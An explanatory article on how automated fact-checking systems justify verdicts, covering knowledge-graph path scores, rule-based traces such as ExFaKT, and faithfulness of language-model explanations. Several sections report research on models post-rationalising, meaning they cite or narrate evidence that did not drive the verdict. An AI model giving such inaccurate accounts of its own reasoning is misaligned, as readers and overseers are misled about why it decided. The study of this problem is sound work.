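# Explaining the verdicts of automated claim verification: knowledge-graph traces, evidence chains and whether they show what the model relied on

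## What an explained verdict is and what it is meant to show

Automated claim verification software takes a factual claim, finds evidence that bears on it and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Some systems use finer scales borrowed from fact-checking organisations, with labels such as "mostly true". Many systems also return an explanation, which may be a set of linked facts, a few passages or a paragraph of reasons. The field grew out of journalism, where checking a single claim can take a professional hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021).

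Guo and colleagues split automated fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, such as a figure for last month's COVID-19 cases but not "water is wet". Evidence retrieval searches a source such as Wikipedia, news articles or government tables. Claim verification predicts a verdict and produces a justification for it. Systems commonly treat verdict prediction as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text, taken as true, makes a second text true, makes it false or leaves it open. Most systems do not assess the evidence, so they would label a claim supported if it matched a mistaken encyclopedia entry. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels supported and refuted to true and false.

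Many current systems use a language model for one or more of these steps. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given a claim and some evidence, the model continues the text with a verdict and, on request, with reasons. Training also leaves a great deal of factual information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model can often return the right verdict without being given any evidence. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge.

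Other systems check claims against a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (London, city_in, UK). Because the object of one triple can be the subject of another, a program can follow links from one fact to the next. DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, is a common choice. Guo and colleagues note that turning a claim into triples is not trivial, and that even the largest graphs lack many true facts, so a missing link does not show that a claim is false.

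### One claim, three explanations

*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) uses the example claim that the director of the film *Interstellar* was born in 1960. Retrieval returns three sentences: one names Christopher Nolan as the director, one gives his date of birth as 30 July 1970, and one describes *Interstellar* as a science fiction film from 2014. The verdict is "refuted", and a system could explain it in several ways.

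A trace over a knowledge graph would consist of the triples (Interstellar, director, Christopher Nolan) and (Christopher Nolan, birth_year, 1970), together with a rule that nobody has two birth years. The refutation depends on this easily overlooked rule, because without it a recorded birth year of 1970 does not contradict one of 1960.

An evidence chain would join the sentence about the director to the sentence about the birth date through the name they share. Both are needed, because the first has no date and the second has no connection to the film on its own. The sentence about 2014 is on topic but adds nothing to the verdict, so displaying it would pad the chain.

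A justification puts the same material into running text: Nolan directed *Interstellar*, and he was born in 1970 rather than 1960, so the claim is false. Eldifrawi and colleagues contrast this with a bare summary, which mentions that Nolan, born in 1970, is the director and leaves the reader to notice the mismatch. They count the stepwise version as self-explainable because the method they have in mind splits the claim into parts and checks each part against the evidence. But this depends on the method, since another system could produce exactly the same sentences after reaching its verdict in a different way.

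An older form of explanation marks important words in the claim or the evidence. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, compared ten systems. Six highlighted parts of the input using attention weights (numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each part), two mined rules from knowledge graphs and two wrote summaries. Attention weights are a doubtful guide to what a model relied on, since Guo and colleagues report that researchers could sometimes delete highly weighted words without changing the prediction, while some words with low weights were decisive. In 2024, Eldifrawi and colleagues found that justifications in ordinary language dominated recent research, mainly because readers understand them most easily.

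### Explanation as a task of its own

For most of its short history, the field worked on getting the verdict right. Kotonya and Toni added explanation to the pipeline as a separate sub-task. All ten systems in their survey explained single predictions, and only the final step from evidence to verdict. None explained why the system had selected those sentences over others. A few months later, in the thesis *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (January 2021), Augenstein still found the available solutions lacking. Models were growing larger at the time, and EU legislation had begun to require explanations from models that inform decisions.

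Guo and colleagues then made justification production one of the two halves of claim verification. They argued that displaying the retrieved evidence is a "rather weak baseline" for it, because a list of sources leaves out how the system used them, which background assumptions it added and what reasoning led to the verdict. In the *Interstellar* case, a reader who sees three sentences under the word "refuted" still has to work out which two matter, and cannot be sure that the system used any of them.

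They give two motives for explaining verdicts. The first is that fact-checkers have to persuade readers, and calling a claim false often isn't enough. The second is that users of a black-box model need some view of how it reaches its verdicts. These motives call for different things, because an explanation can persuade readers without describing the model accurately, or describe it accurately without persuading anyone.

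### Four questions about an explained verdict

Whether the verdict is correct depends on the claim and the world. In experiments, researchers judge correctness by whether the verdict matches the label that human annotators gave the claim.

An explanation is grounded if the evidence supports everything in it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) gives an example of an ungrounded one. The claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020, and the evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. Devasier forced a model to defend the wrong verdict, "refuted", and it wrote, fluently but without support from the evidence, that the confirmation had taken place on September 26.

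*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its verdict. Much later work has adopted these definitions. Readers can judge plausibility from their own reactions, but they cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who already understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They also reject treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies what the model did and so loses something, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, and for which inputs.

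Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. Suppose a system compared the 1960 in the claim with the 2014 in the sentence about the film's release and refuted the claim because they differed. The verdict would be correct, and an explanation that reported the comparison would be faithful but wholly implausible. A developer would still find it useful. Guo and colleagues say more generally that a good justification should reflect the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is right.

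In the more troubling reverse case, a language model receives the same claim and the same three sentences, returns "refuted", and writes that Nolan directed the film and was born in 1970, not 1960. The verdict is correct, the sentences support every statement, and most readers would be satisfied. But if the model's weights already linked Nolan with 1970, that link alone could have produced the verdict. In that case, the model would still return "refuted" if the evidence were removed or if the birth date in it were changed to 1960. The justification would then present the retrieved sentences as the basis of the verdict when they played no part in it.

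Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the same problem for citations and call it post-rationalisation. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or produced it from its weights and then looked for a document that fitted. The output is identical in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show which happened.

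It is hard to say how often this happens in claim verification, but the conditions for it are common. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model it tested beat chance on three sets of claims with no evidence supplied, and that adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by at most 0.20. Besides stored knowledge, models can use quirks in a dataset as shortcuts. FEVER is a widely used set of about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model that saw only the claims in FEVER reached 61.5% accuracy, against 88.9% for one that also saw the evidence and the 33% expected if the claims alone held no clues to the verdict. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) traced much of the problem to quirks in the dataset,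 showing that models trained on FEVER did worse on pairs of claims and evidence rebalanced so that the claim alone was no help.

These results show that a correct verdict is weak grounds for believing that the model used the evidence presented with it. They do not prove that models ignore the evidence they are given, and the gains from adding evidence suggest that it often matters. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) examines the model's internal state instead, comparing its state when told to judge strictly by the evidence with its state when told to use general knowledge. On a set of climate claims, the states were closer to the general-knowledge condition than on other data, even in a model trained to stay with the evidence.

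A more direct demonstration comes from question answering. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a seven-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Citations moved this way about 14% and 15% of the time on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third set and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates may not carry over from citations to verdicts on claims, but a justification that cites its sources can have the same fault.

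### A warning about the word "faithful"

Papers use "faithfulness" for several properties, and the confusion is worst in this area. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects what it calls faithfulness hallucination in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents. Here faithfulness means groundedness, or whether the source text supports the output. *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in explicitly distinguishing consistency with the reasoning behind a prediction from consistency with the surrounding context, and it says its own fact-checking work follows the line concerned with context. It also describes *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024), in which several language models debate and revise an explanation, as work on matching explanations to evidence.

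Eldifrawi and colleagues use "faithfulness" for another property, agreement between the justification and the verdict. Wallat and colleagues make groundedness part of faithfulness, calling a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. For Jacovi and Goldberg, however, a faithful explanation might expose an error that the evidence does not support. A high faithfulness score therefore means little without knowing whether the explanation was compared with the evidence, the verdict or the workings of the model.

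### How the explanation and the verdict are connected

How far an explanation can stray from the model's reasoning depends a good deal on how the system is built. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main designs in terms of probabilities, but simple functions are enough to show how they differ. In these functions, *c* is the claim, *E* the evidence, *v* the verdict and *z* the explanation.

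A predict-then-explain system first computes the verdict, *v* = *f*(*c*, *E*), and then the explanation, *z* = *g*(*c*, *E*, *v*). Nothing in *g* has to resemble anything in *f*. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns what such explanations look like, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to illustrate plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Some early systems separated the two steps completely, without passing the verdict to the text generator, so the justification could contradict the verdict, as Eldifrawi and colleagues observe. Passing the verdict along makes contradictions less likely, but it does nothing to make the stated reasons the ones that led to the verdict. Joint systems, in which one model produces both outputs, may also improve consistency, but sharing a model does not guarantee that the verdict and the explanation depend on the same evidence.

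Explain-then-predict reverses the order, producing the justification *z* = *g*(*c*, *E*) first and then the verdict *v* = *f*(*c*, *E*, *z*). This allows the justification to influence the verdict, since an ordinary language model writes one token after another and can use what it has already written. It doesn't guarantee that influence, because *c* and *E* are still inputs to *f*, and the model can reach its verdict from the claim and its own weights without using the justification.

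A model may even settle on its verdict before it writes the justification printed above it. Devasier studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in all parts of its output over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. On 500 real-world claims, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps and filled in the reasons afterwards, even when instructed to give the justification first. When Devasier withheld the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. So the justification could affect the verdict when most of it came first, and it mostly made the verdict worse. The study tested one fairly small model of an unusual kind and supplied it with the correct evidence, so we can conclude little from it about ordinary language models.

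A stricter design computes the verdict from the displayed explanation alone, *v* = *f*(*z*), where *z* includes the claim in the form the system checks. This makes the explanation faithful by construction. A simple version splits a claim into parts, displays a finding for each part, and returns "supported" only if every part holds. Some rule-based traces work this way, as do systems that build a proof and read the verdict from it.

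Even here, the guarantee covers only the step from *z* to *v*. How *g* selected those facts, or determined that part of the claim holds, may be as opaque as before, particularly if *g* used a language model to do so. Attention weights once had a reputation for being "inherently interpretable", and Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such description of a model as a claim that still needs testing.

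## Tracing a claim with rules over a knowledge graph and text

A program that checks a claim against a knowledge graph can follow a few links, compute a verdict from them and show the reader the same links. Such a trace has a good chance of being faithful by construction. Whether it also gives the reader a good reason to accept the verdict depends on what connects the displayed facts to the claim. In early systems, the only connection was a path in the graph. Later systems added rules that tie certain kinds of fact to the claim, so the quality of the trace came to depend on the quality of the rules.

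### Scoring paths in the graph

Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, turned DBpedia into a network of 3 million entities and about 23 million links, and measured how closely the subject and object of a claim are connected in it. A direct link scores 1. Otherwise, the program looks for the path with the highest value of

*W* = 1 / (1 + Σ log *k*(*v*)),

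where the sum runs over the entities between subject and object, and *k*(*v*) is the number of facts in which entity *v* takes part. The logarithm penalises generic entities. With natural logarithms, a path through a single entity with 10 links scores 0.30, and a path through one with 10,000 links scores 0.10. Two people who both have a link to "United States" may have little else in common, whereas a shared link to an obscure enzyme is more telling.

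To test the method, they deleted the links that directly stated the true claims and had the program score every pairing of subject and object. True claims outscored false ones 95% of the time for directors of Oscar-winning films, 98% for US presidents and their spouses, and 95% for the capitals of countries. For the capitals of US states, the figure was only 61%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

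The score does not depend on the relation in the claim, because the network records only that two entities are linked. "Ann married Bob" and "Ann sued Bob" would get the same score from the same path. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledged that this restricts the method to very simple relations such as "is a". The best path would be a faithful explanation of the score, since it alone determines the score, but it might give no reason to believe the claim.

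*Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues, 2017) also takes the claim's relation into account. It treats two relations as similar if they tend to occur next to the same other relations in the graph. Its method, Knowledge Stream, treats links as pipes that are wider when their relation resembles the one in the claim and narrower when they lead to a generic entity. The program sends as much flow as possible from subject to object. Each path contributes the capacity of its narrowest pipe multiplied by *W*, and the sum is the truth score. For the claim that Malcolm Gladwell wrote *David and Goliath*, the strongest path runs through *What the Dog Saw*, the Gladwell book next to it in sequence. A weaker path runs through *The Tipping Point*, which has the same publisher. The computation took an average of 356 seconds per claim on a laptop.

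These paths are more relevant, but the reader still has to work out why sharing a publisher would be evidence of authorship. The survey *Fact Checking over Knowledge Graphs* (Qudus, Röder and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example. One path connects Barack and Michelle Obama through the occupation of lawyer, and another through a child they share. Only the second is closely related to marriage. Some methods compare true and false examples of a relation to learn which patterns of links tend to accompany it. A pattern such as "two people with a child in common are often married" is already close to a rule.

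### Horn rules and the definition of a trace

A Horn rule has one conclusion and one or more conditions, as in

citizenOf(X, Y) ← mayorOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y).

The conclusion on the left is the head, the conditions on the right are the body, and each condition or conclusion is an atom. The capital letters are variables, and if a program finds values for them that make every atom in the body true, it can derive the head. With Sadiq Khan for X, London for Z and the UK for Y, it derives that Khan is a citizen of the UK. Mayors are normally citizens of the country their city is in, but the rule can't express that there may be exceptions.

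*ExFaKT* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2019) used such rules to help curators of knowledge graphs decide whether to accept a candidate fact. Earlier tools gave curators a numerical score or searched for sentences that stated the fact outright. But many facts are seldom stated outright. Articles rarely mention the citizenship of London's mayor, for example, although many of them call him the mayor. A rule lets the system replace a hard-to-find fact with others that are easier to find, some in text and some in the graph. Gad-Elrab and colleagues call the result a semantic trace.

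The formal definition involves a claim *q*, a knowledge graph *G*, a collection of texts *T* and a set of rules Π. *I*<sub>T</sub> is the set of facts that a text search finds in *T*. For any set of facts *E*, Π<sup>∞</sup>(*E*) contains *E* itself and everything the rules can derive from it, however many steps that takes. *E* is an explanation of *q* if

*E* ⊆ *G* ∪ *I*<sub>T</sub> and *q* ∈ Π<sup>∞</sup>(*E*).

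So every fact in the explanation must come from the graph or the texts, and the rules must be able to derive the claim from those facts. These conditions are quite permissive. The rules need not be reliable, and they are not part of *E*, which contains only facts. *E* can also include irrelevant facts, because adding a fact never blocks a Horn derivation. And if a text states the claim directly, the claim counts as its own explanation. Gad-Elrab and colleagues therefore preferred explanations that contain few facts, use few rules, and draw as much as possible on the graph, which they considered usually more reliable than text.

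### Working back from the claim

ExFaKT works backwards from the claim with two operations. Deriving everything that follows from the evidence would mean extracting every fact from every text, which would take far too much computation.

*Bind* looks for values of an atom's variables that turn the atom into a known fact. It searches the graph, and also the text, where it uses dictionaries of paraphrases and alternative names. *Rewrite* finds a rule whose head matches an atom and replaces the atom with the rule's body. An atom's depth is the number of rewritings that led to it, so the claim has depth 0, the atoms that replace it have depth 1, and so on. A fact that bind finds for an atom has the same depth as the atom. Since rules can lead to one another indefinitely, ExFaKT stops rewriting at a maximum depth, set to five in most of the experiments.

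The worked example is the claim influencedBy(nolan, lucas), that Christopher Nolan was influenced by George Lucas. The graph contains isDirector(nolan), directed(lucas, star_wars) and directed(lucas, american_graffiti). There are two rules. The first connects a director to whoever made a film that inspired him or her:

r1: influencedBy(A, B) ← isDirector(A), directed(B, F), inspiredBy(A, F)

The second derives the inspiration itself:

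r2: inspiredBy(A, F) ← liked(A, F), isArtist(A)

The claim is in neither the graph nor the text, so ExFaKT rewrites it with r1. That leaves three atoms at depth 1: isDirector(nolan), directed(lucas, F) and inspiredBy(nolan, F). The first is in the graph. The second matches two facts in the graph, so the search splits into one branch for *Star Wars* and one for *American Graffiti*. In the first branch, the remaining atom is inspiredBy(nolan, star_wars). The graph lacks it, but the text search finds it, and the first trace is complete:

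isDirector(nolan), directed(lucas, star_wars), inspiredBy(nolan, star_wars).

ExFaKT doesn't rewrite a fact that it has found in the graph. The last fact here came from text, however, so the system goes on looking for something firmer. Rule r2 replaces it with liked(nolan, star_wars) and isArtist(nolan), both at depth 2. If the text search finds these as well, they give a second trace:

isDirector(nolan), directed(lucas, star_wars), liked(nolan, star_wars), isArtist(nolan).

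The *American Graffiti* branch goes through the same steps, and produces a trace only if the text connects Nolan with that film.

Because this search can grow very large, ExFaKT starts with candidates that have few atoms and low depth. Within a candidate, it processes atoms without variables first and favours atoms that match something in the graph. It can then stop after the first few traces, which should be the short ones with the most support from the graph.

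### What the confidence score leaves out

To compare traces, Gad-Elrab and colleagues give each one a confidence score:

confidence(*E*) = (1/|*E*|) Σ trust(source of *a*) / depth(*a*),

where the sum runs over the atoms *a* in the trace, and trust is 1 for the graph and 0.5 for text. In the first Nolan trace, all three facts have depth 1 and one comes from text, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. In the second, the two facts from text have depth 2 and contribute 0.25 each, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.63. The shorter trace wins, as intended.

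The formula as printed divides by zero if a text directly states that Lucas influenced Nolan, because that fact has depth 0. Yet Gad-Elrab and colleagues treat such a find as the most concise explanation possible. One way to fix the formula is to count depth from 1. The direct statement would then score 0.5, and the two traces 0.42 and 0.33.

More seriously, the score ignores how reliable the rules are. Another rule in the paper is citizenOf(X, Y) ← grewUpIn(X, Y). If the graph records where someone grew up, this rule gives a trace with one fact at depth 1 and a perfect score of 1. The trace for Sadiq Khan, with his office from a news article and London's location from the graph, scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Yet many people grow up in a country without being citizens of it, whereas few non-citizens become mayor of its capital. A valid derivation from a weak rule is still weak evidence. Rule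 r2 is also weak, because it infers that an artist was inspired by every film they liked.

A reader can catch a faulty rule only if the interface shows it. *Tracy* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2019), the interface built for ExFaKT, shows the rules behind each result. The user picks a knowledge graph and text sources, sets how far to trust each text source, and enters a claim and some rules. Tracy returns a card for each trace with its facts, the rules that joined them, and the confidence score. For each fact from text, the card also gives up to five matching sentences, with links to the pages they came from. A reader can therefore accept every fact on a card and still reject the conclusion because a rule is wrong.

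### What the experiments measured

For the main test, Gad-Elrab and colleagues used 300 true facts, 50 for each of six relations, and about 20 rules per relation. They chose the rules from the best ones that a mining program had found in the YAGO knowledge graph, and added some of their own. Recall was the share of facts for which the system found at least one explanation, good or bad.

| Evidence | Method | Recall |
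|---|---|---|
| Graph | rules | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | direct mentions | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia | rules | 0.29 |
| Graph and Wikipedia | rules | 0.50 |
| Web | direct mentions | 0.41 |
| Web | rules | 0.73 |
| Graph and web | rules | 0.90 |

Applying rules to Wikipedia alone raised recall only slightly. Most of the gain came from combining Wikipedia with the knowledge graph. For example, ExFaKT supported the claim that Guatemala had won a Nobel Prize by combining a sentence about the Guatemalan poet Miguel Asturias with a fact in the graph about his prize. Recall didn't rise at all for claims about mayors, whom texts tend to name directly.

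The test somewhat favored the method. Three of the relations were missing from the graph, so the researchers generated facts for them with simple logical rules and then deleted half of the facts they had used. A system that searches with rules has an advantage on such facts. This advantage can't fully explain the gains, though, because results for the relation between politicians and their countries, whose facts were sampled directly from YAGO, rose from 0.02 to 0.42 with Wikipedia and from 0.16 to 0.92 with the web.

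The researchers then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge the facts from the explanations alone, with five workers for each explanation. Judging a fact took an average of 27 seconds with a trace and 51 seconds with ordinary search results, and the judgements from traces were better. The researchers also measured precision at five, the share of explained facts for which at least one of the first five explanations persuaded a majority of workers. It was 0.87 with the graph and Wikipedia and 0.97 with the graph and the web, compared with 0.85 for direct mentions in either source.

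Precision at five slightly overstates ExFaKT's advantage over direct search, because the web version of ExFaKT supplied nearly four explanations per fact and so had more chances to persuade than direct search, which supplied one. On the first explanation alone, ExFaKT did slightly worse than direct mentions, by 6 points with Wikipedia and 2 with the web. For 35% of the traces built from the graph and Wikipedia, most workers answered "no" although every fact was true, compared with 4% for direct mentions in Wikipedia.

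Agreement among the workers was also low, at 0.35 for the Wikipedia explanations and 0.03 for those from the web, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This statistic tends to fall when nearly all the answers are the same, which is likely in a set of true facts, so 0.03 may overstate the disagreement. Even so, it is weak support for a precision of 0.97. Workers found traces easier to judge when they used fewer facts from text and fewer rules, so the preference for short traces based on the graph seems sensible.

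The study's biggest limitation is that it contained no false facts, so a worker who accepted everything would have had a perfect record. The results show that traces can lead people to accept true claims, and to do so faster, but a persuasive trace for a false claim might have worked just as well. A study has to include wrong answers, as some later reader studies do, to test whether traces help people judge claims or only persuade them.

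Results were weaker when the rules came unedited from the mining program. This test used 1,763 true facts from DBpedia, about 100 rules per relation and a maximum depth of two. Recall rose from 0.20 to 0.35, but precision at five was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for direct mentions. So the precision in the main experiment was partly due to people selecting and adding to the rules.

### Rules that refute

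The rules described so far can only support a claim. Refuting one takes a different kind of rule, like the one about birth years in the *Interstellar* example. To refute claims, ExFaKT defines a negative counterpart for each relation, such as not_citizenOf, and searches for traces that lead to it.

Gad-Elrab and colleagues used this to build a simple automatic checker. It collects up to five traces for a claim and up to five against it, averages the confidence scores on each side, and subtracts one average from the other. The verdict depends only on these traces and their scores, so showing all of them would be a faithful explanation by construction.

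The ExFaKT paper compares its checker with TruthFinder, an older method that counts votes from documents and weights them by source. On 275 claims about politicians, the checker had a recall of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.73 and 0.79 for TruthFinder. On DBpedia, its recall was about the same (0.68 against 0.66) and its accuracy lower (0.93 against 0.97). Accuracy here meant how often a true fact scored at least as high as a false alternative, so ties counted as successes. The two methods performed about equally well, but ExFaKT also produced traces. Many of its failures involved marriages and offices, which change over time in ways that its rules could not express.

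Someone has to supply the rules. Gad-Elrab and colleagues gave ten students, most of whom had never seen a logical rule, a 20-minute introduction and then half an hour to write some. The students wrote 96 rules, of which the researchers judged 47 strong and 34 valid but limited to typical cases, like the rule about growing up in a country. The other 15 were wrong, including one under which the leader of an organisation is not a member of it.

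This is a good result for half an hour, but the students did much better with supporting rules than with refuting ones. Each student chose five relations and was supposed to write at least one supporting and one refuting rule for each, so there should have been at least 50 refuting rules. They wrote 27, and only 10 of those were strong, compared with 37 of the 69 supporting rules.

Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, obtained both kinds of rule automatically with a mining program called RuDiK. To learn a refuting rule, RuDiK needs examples of false facts, which knowledge graphs don't store. For marriage, it picks two people whom the graph connects in some other way but does not list as married to each other, and at least one of them must have a recorded spouse. A parent and child would often qualify, so the program can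 learn from such pairs that people don't marry their own children.

Under one mined rule, a person born after a company's founding year did not found the company. This rule refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet, because the company was founded in 1911 and Musk was born in 1971. Another rule supports the claim that William Durant founded Chevrolet, because he was a key person there and founded another company, General Motors, with the same product. The graph did not list Chevrolet's product, so a text-mining program searched the web and returned a probability of 0.57 that the product was automobiles.

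With this many uncertain rules and facts, some will contradict each other. Ahmadi and colleagues resolve the conflicts with probabilistic answer set programming. Each rule has a support *s*, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well it fitted the examples, and gets the weight ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The Musk rule, with support 0.97, has a weight of about 3.5, and the Durant rule, with support 0.75, has a weight of about 1.1. A solver scores each consistent set of conclusions, called a stable model, by the exponential of the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The verdict comes from the most probable model. A rule of infinite weight stops a claim from being both true and false.

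Weighting the rules made a large difference. For claims about where someone died, unweighted rules left 99 of 100 true claims and all 100 false ones undecided, because supporting and refuting rules cancelled out. With weights, the system got 58 of the true claims right and none wrong, and 62 of the false ones right and 11 wrong. Adding web evidence raised the correct answers to 62 and 78, but also led to 21 errors on the true claims. A classifier that learned from paths in the graph labelled almost everything true, getting 96 of the true claims right but only 7 of the false ones. Over all four relations tested, the full system had an average F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, against 0.77 for the classifier. These results call for some caution because the false test claims came from the same procedure as the false examples used in mining.

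The explanations that Ahmadi and colleagues print show that such traces can give weak reasons for a verdict. Their system correctly concluded that Glen Cook wrote the novel *Cold Copper Tears*, and gave two reasons. One was that Cook wrote the next book in the series. The other was that he writes fantasy and the previous book in the series was fantasy, which would apply equally to any fantasy author. In another case, the system rejected the claim that Michael White had studied at the University of Texas at Austin. Among its reasons were that he worked there, though he could have done both, and that he had studied at two other universities. The second reason undermines itself, since it shows that White attended more than one university.

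These traces are faithful because the system did use those rules. They also show a developer which rules to remove. But several are poor arguments for the verdict, and a reader who skimmed them for relevant names and facts might not notice.

### How mining programs judge a rule

The odd rules result from how mining works. AMIE, the program that produced the mined rules in ExFaKT, looks for combinations of links that tend to occur together and rates them by counting. Suppose a graph contains 200 mayors whose city has a known country, and lists 150 of them as citizens of that country. AMIE would give the mayor rule a support of 150 and a standard confidence of 150/200 = 0.75. If the graph holds 3,000 citizenship facts in total, the rule's head coverage is 150/3,000 = 0.05.

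These numbers don't show whether a rule holds for a reason or by coincidence. They also depend on what the graph contains, since the 50 mayors without a recorded citizenship count against the rule even if all of them are citizens. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) quotes a rule that AMIE found in the Freebase knowledge graph: if a rocket engine uses hydrogen peroxide as its oxidiser, NPO Energomash manufactured it. The rule may fit the engines in Freebase, but another company could also make an engine that uses hydrogen peroxide. *Rule2Text* used AMIE's default settings, which keep any rule with a confidence and head coverage of at least 0.1, so a rule can pass even if the graph confirms only one in ten of its predictions.

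### Rule mining in 2025 and 2026

Rule mining is still in use, but most new work on the reasoning step of verification since 2023 combines a language model with formal logic or a program. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and related topics up to August 2026. For rules and answer set programming in fact-checking, it still points to ExFaKT, AMIE, RuDiK and the system of Ahmadi and colleagues.

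The shift happened for practical reasons. Mining a large graph is slow. *HybridFC* (2024) reports that one program needed at least 45 hours for DBpedia. Mined rules also can't use relations that the graph lacks. The older systems take a single triple as input, while most claims arrive as sentences. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives this as the reason path-scoring methods do not apply directly to a language model's free text, which may contain many facts about entities that are not in the graph.

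A language model can translate sentences into triples or formulas, but if the translation is wrong, the derivation proves something other than what the sentence meant. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it holds up under scrutiny that a bare prediction would not survive. Researchers have measured such errors in legal reasoning, but Kekatos and colleagues found no equivalent study for fact-checking. Natural-logic proofs are one attempt to avoid the translation by working directly on the words of the sentence.

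Path scoring has had a modest revival with help from language models. Graphs often lack the links a path would need, a problem that Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues tackled in *No Need to Be a Know-It-All* (2026). Their system, ShallKnow, extracts facts from Wikipedia articles, partly with a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adds them to Wikidata before path scoring begins. On one set of claims, the probability that COPAAL, a path-scoring method, ranked a true claim above a false one rose from 0.51 to 0.75. On another set, where the graph already had better connections, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. The researchers left out Knowledge Stream and two related methods, which they could not get to run on graphs of this size.

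The added facts make the paths less trustworthy as explanations. Experts checked two samples of 100 added facts and found 86% and 89% correct. If errors are independent, a path with two such links has roughly a one in four chance of containing a mistake, and a reader would have to go back to the article to find it. The added facts also raised the scores of true claims more than they lowered those of false ones. Texts and graphs mostly record what is true, so evidence against a claim remains hard to find.

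The usual benchmarks also don't score the quality of a trace. Kekatos and colleagues note that none of the standard datasets they considered, including FEVER, contains correct derivations to compare against. A system that guesses the right label therefore gets the same score as one whose evidence entails its verdict.

### Putting the rules into plain language

If readers are the last safeguard against a bad rule, they have to understand it. This is hard with Freebase, where a relation can have a name like "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team". Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had language models rewrite mined rules as ordinary sentences. One rule linking two such relations became "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range."

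Three annotators rated the sentences for 100 rules on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.94 for correctness with a plain prompt and 4.21 when the prompt also stated the type of thing each variable stood for. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with a prompt that led it through the rule step by step, scoring 4.67 for correctness and 4.70 for clarity. All the models tested are now old, so the wording of the sentences is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

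Correctness in this study meant that the sentence reproduced every part of the rule in the right logical order, so a perfect rendering of the rocket-engine rule would score 5. The annotators separately rated whether the rules made sense, giving an average of 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 3. In rare cases, Gemini added a comment such as "Note: This rule is likely flawed." That could be more useful than the paraphrase to someone checking a claim, but the researchers did not measure how often such warnings were right. A smooth sentence might also make a bad rule more convincing than the raw notation did. Testing this would require having readers judge claims using the sentences.

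*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that a conclusion drawn by sound rules from true premises can still mislead, because people infer more from a sentence than it strictly entails. For example, "tariffs for France will go up 10%" entails "tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", but readers will take the second sentence to mean that other countries may be affected. ExFaKT's claims are single triples, so they cannot add an alternative in this way, but they can still mislead to a lesser degree. The trace for Guatemala's Nobel Prize shows that a Guatemalan won one, but someone who reads only the claim might suppose that the prize went to the country.

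Chan and colleagues doubt that users who were shown the derivation and left to decide for themselves would inspect it consistently, or notice from the formal steps that the wording of a conclusion was misleading. Users could ask a language model to interpret the trace, but they would then be relying on the model's judgement again. Chan and colleagues base these doubts on research into how people interpret sentences and did not test them on readers of traces.

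## Letting a language model search the graph for evidence

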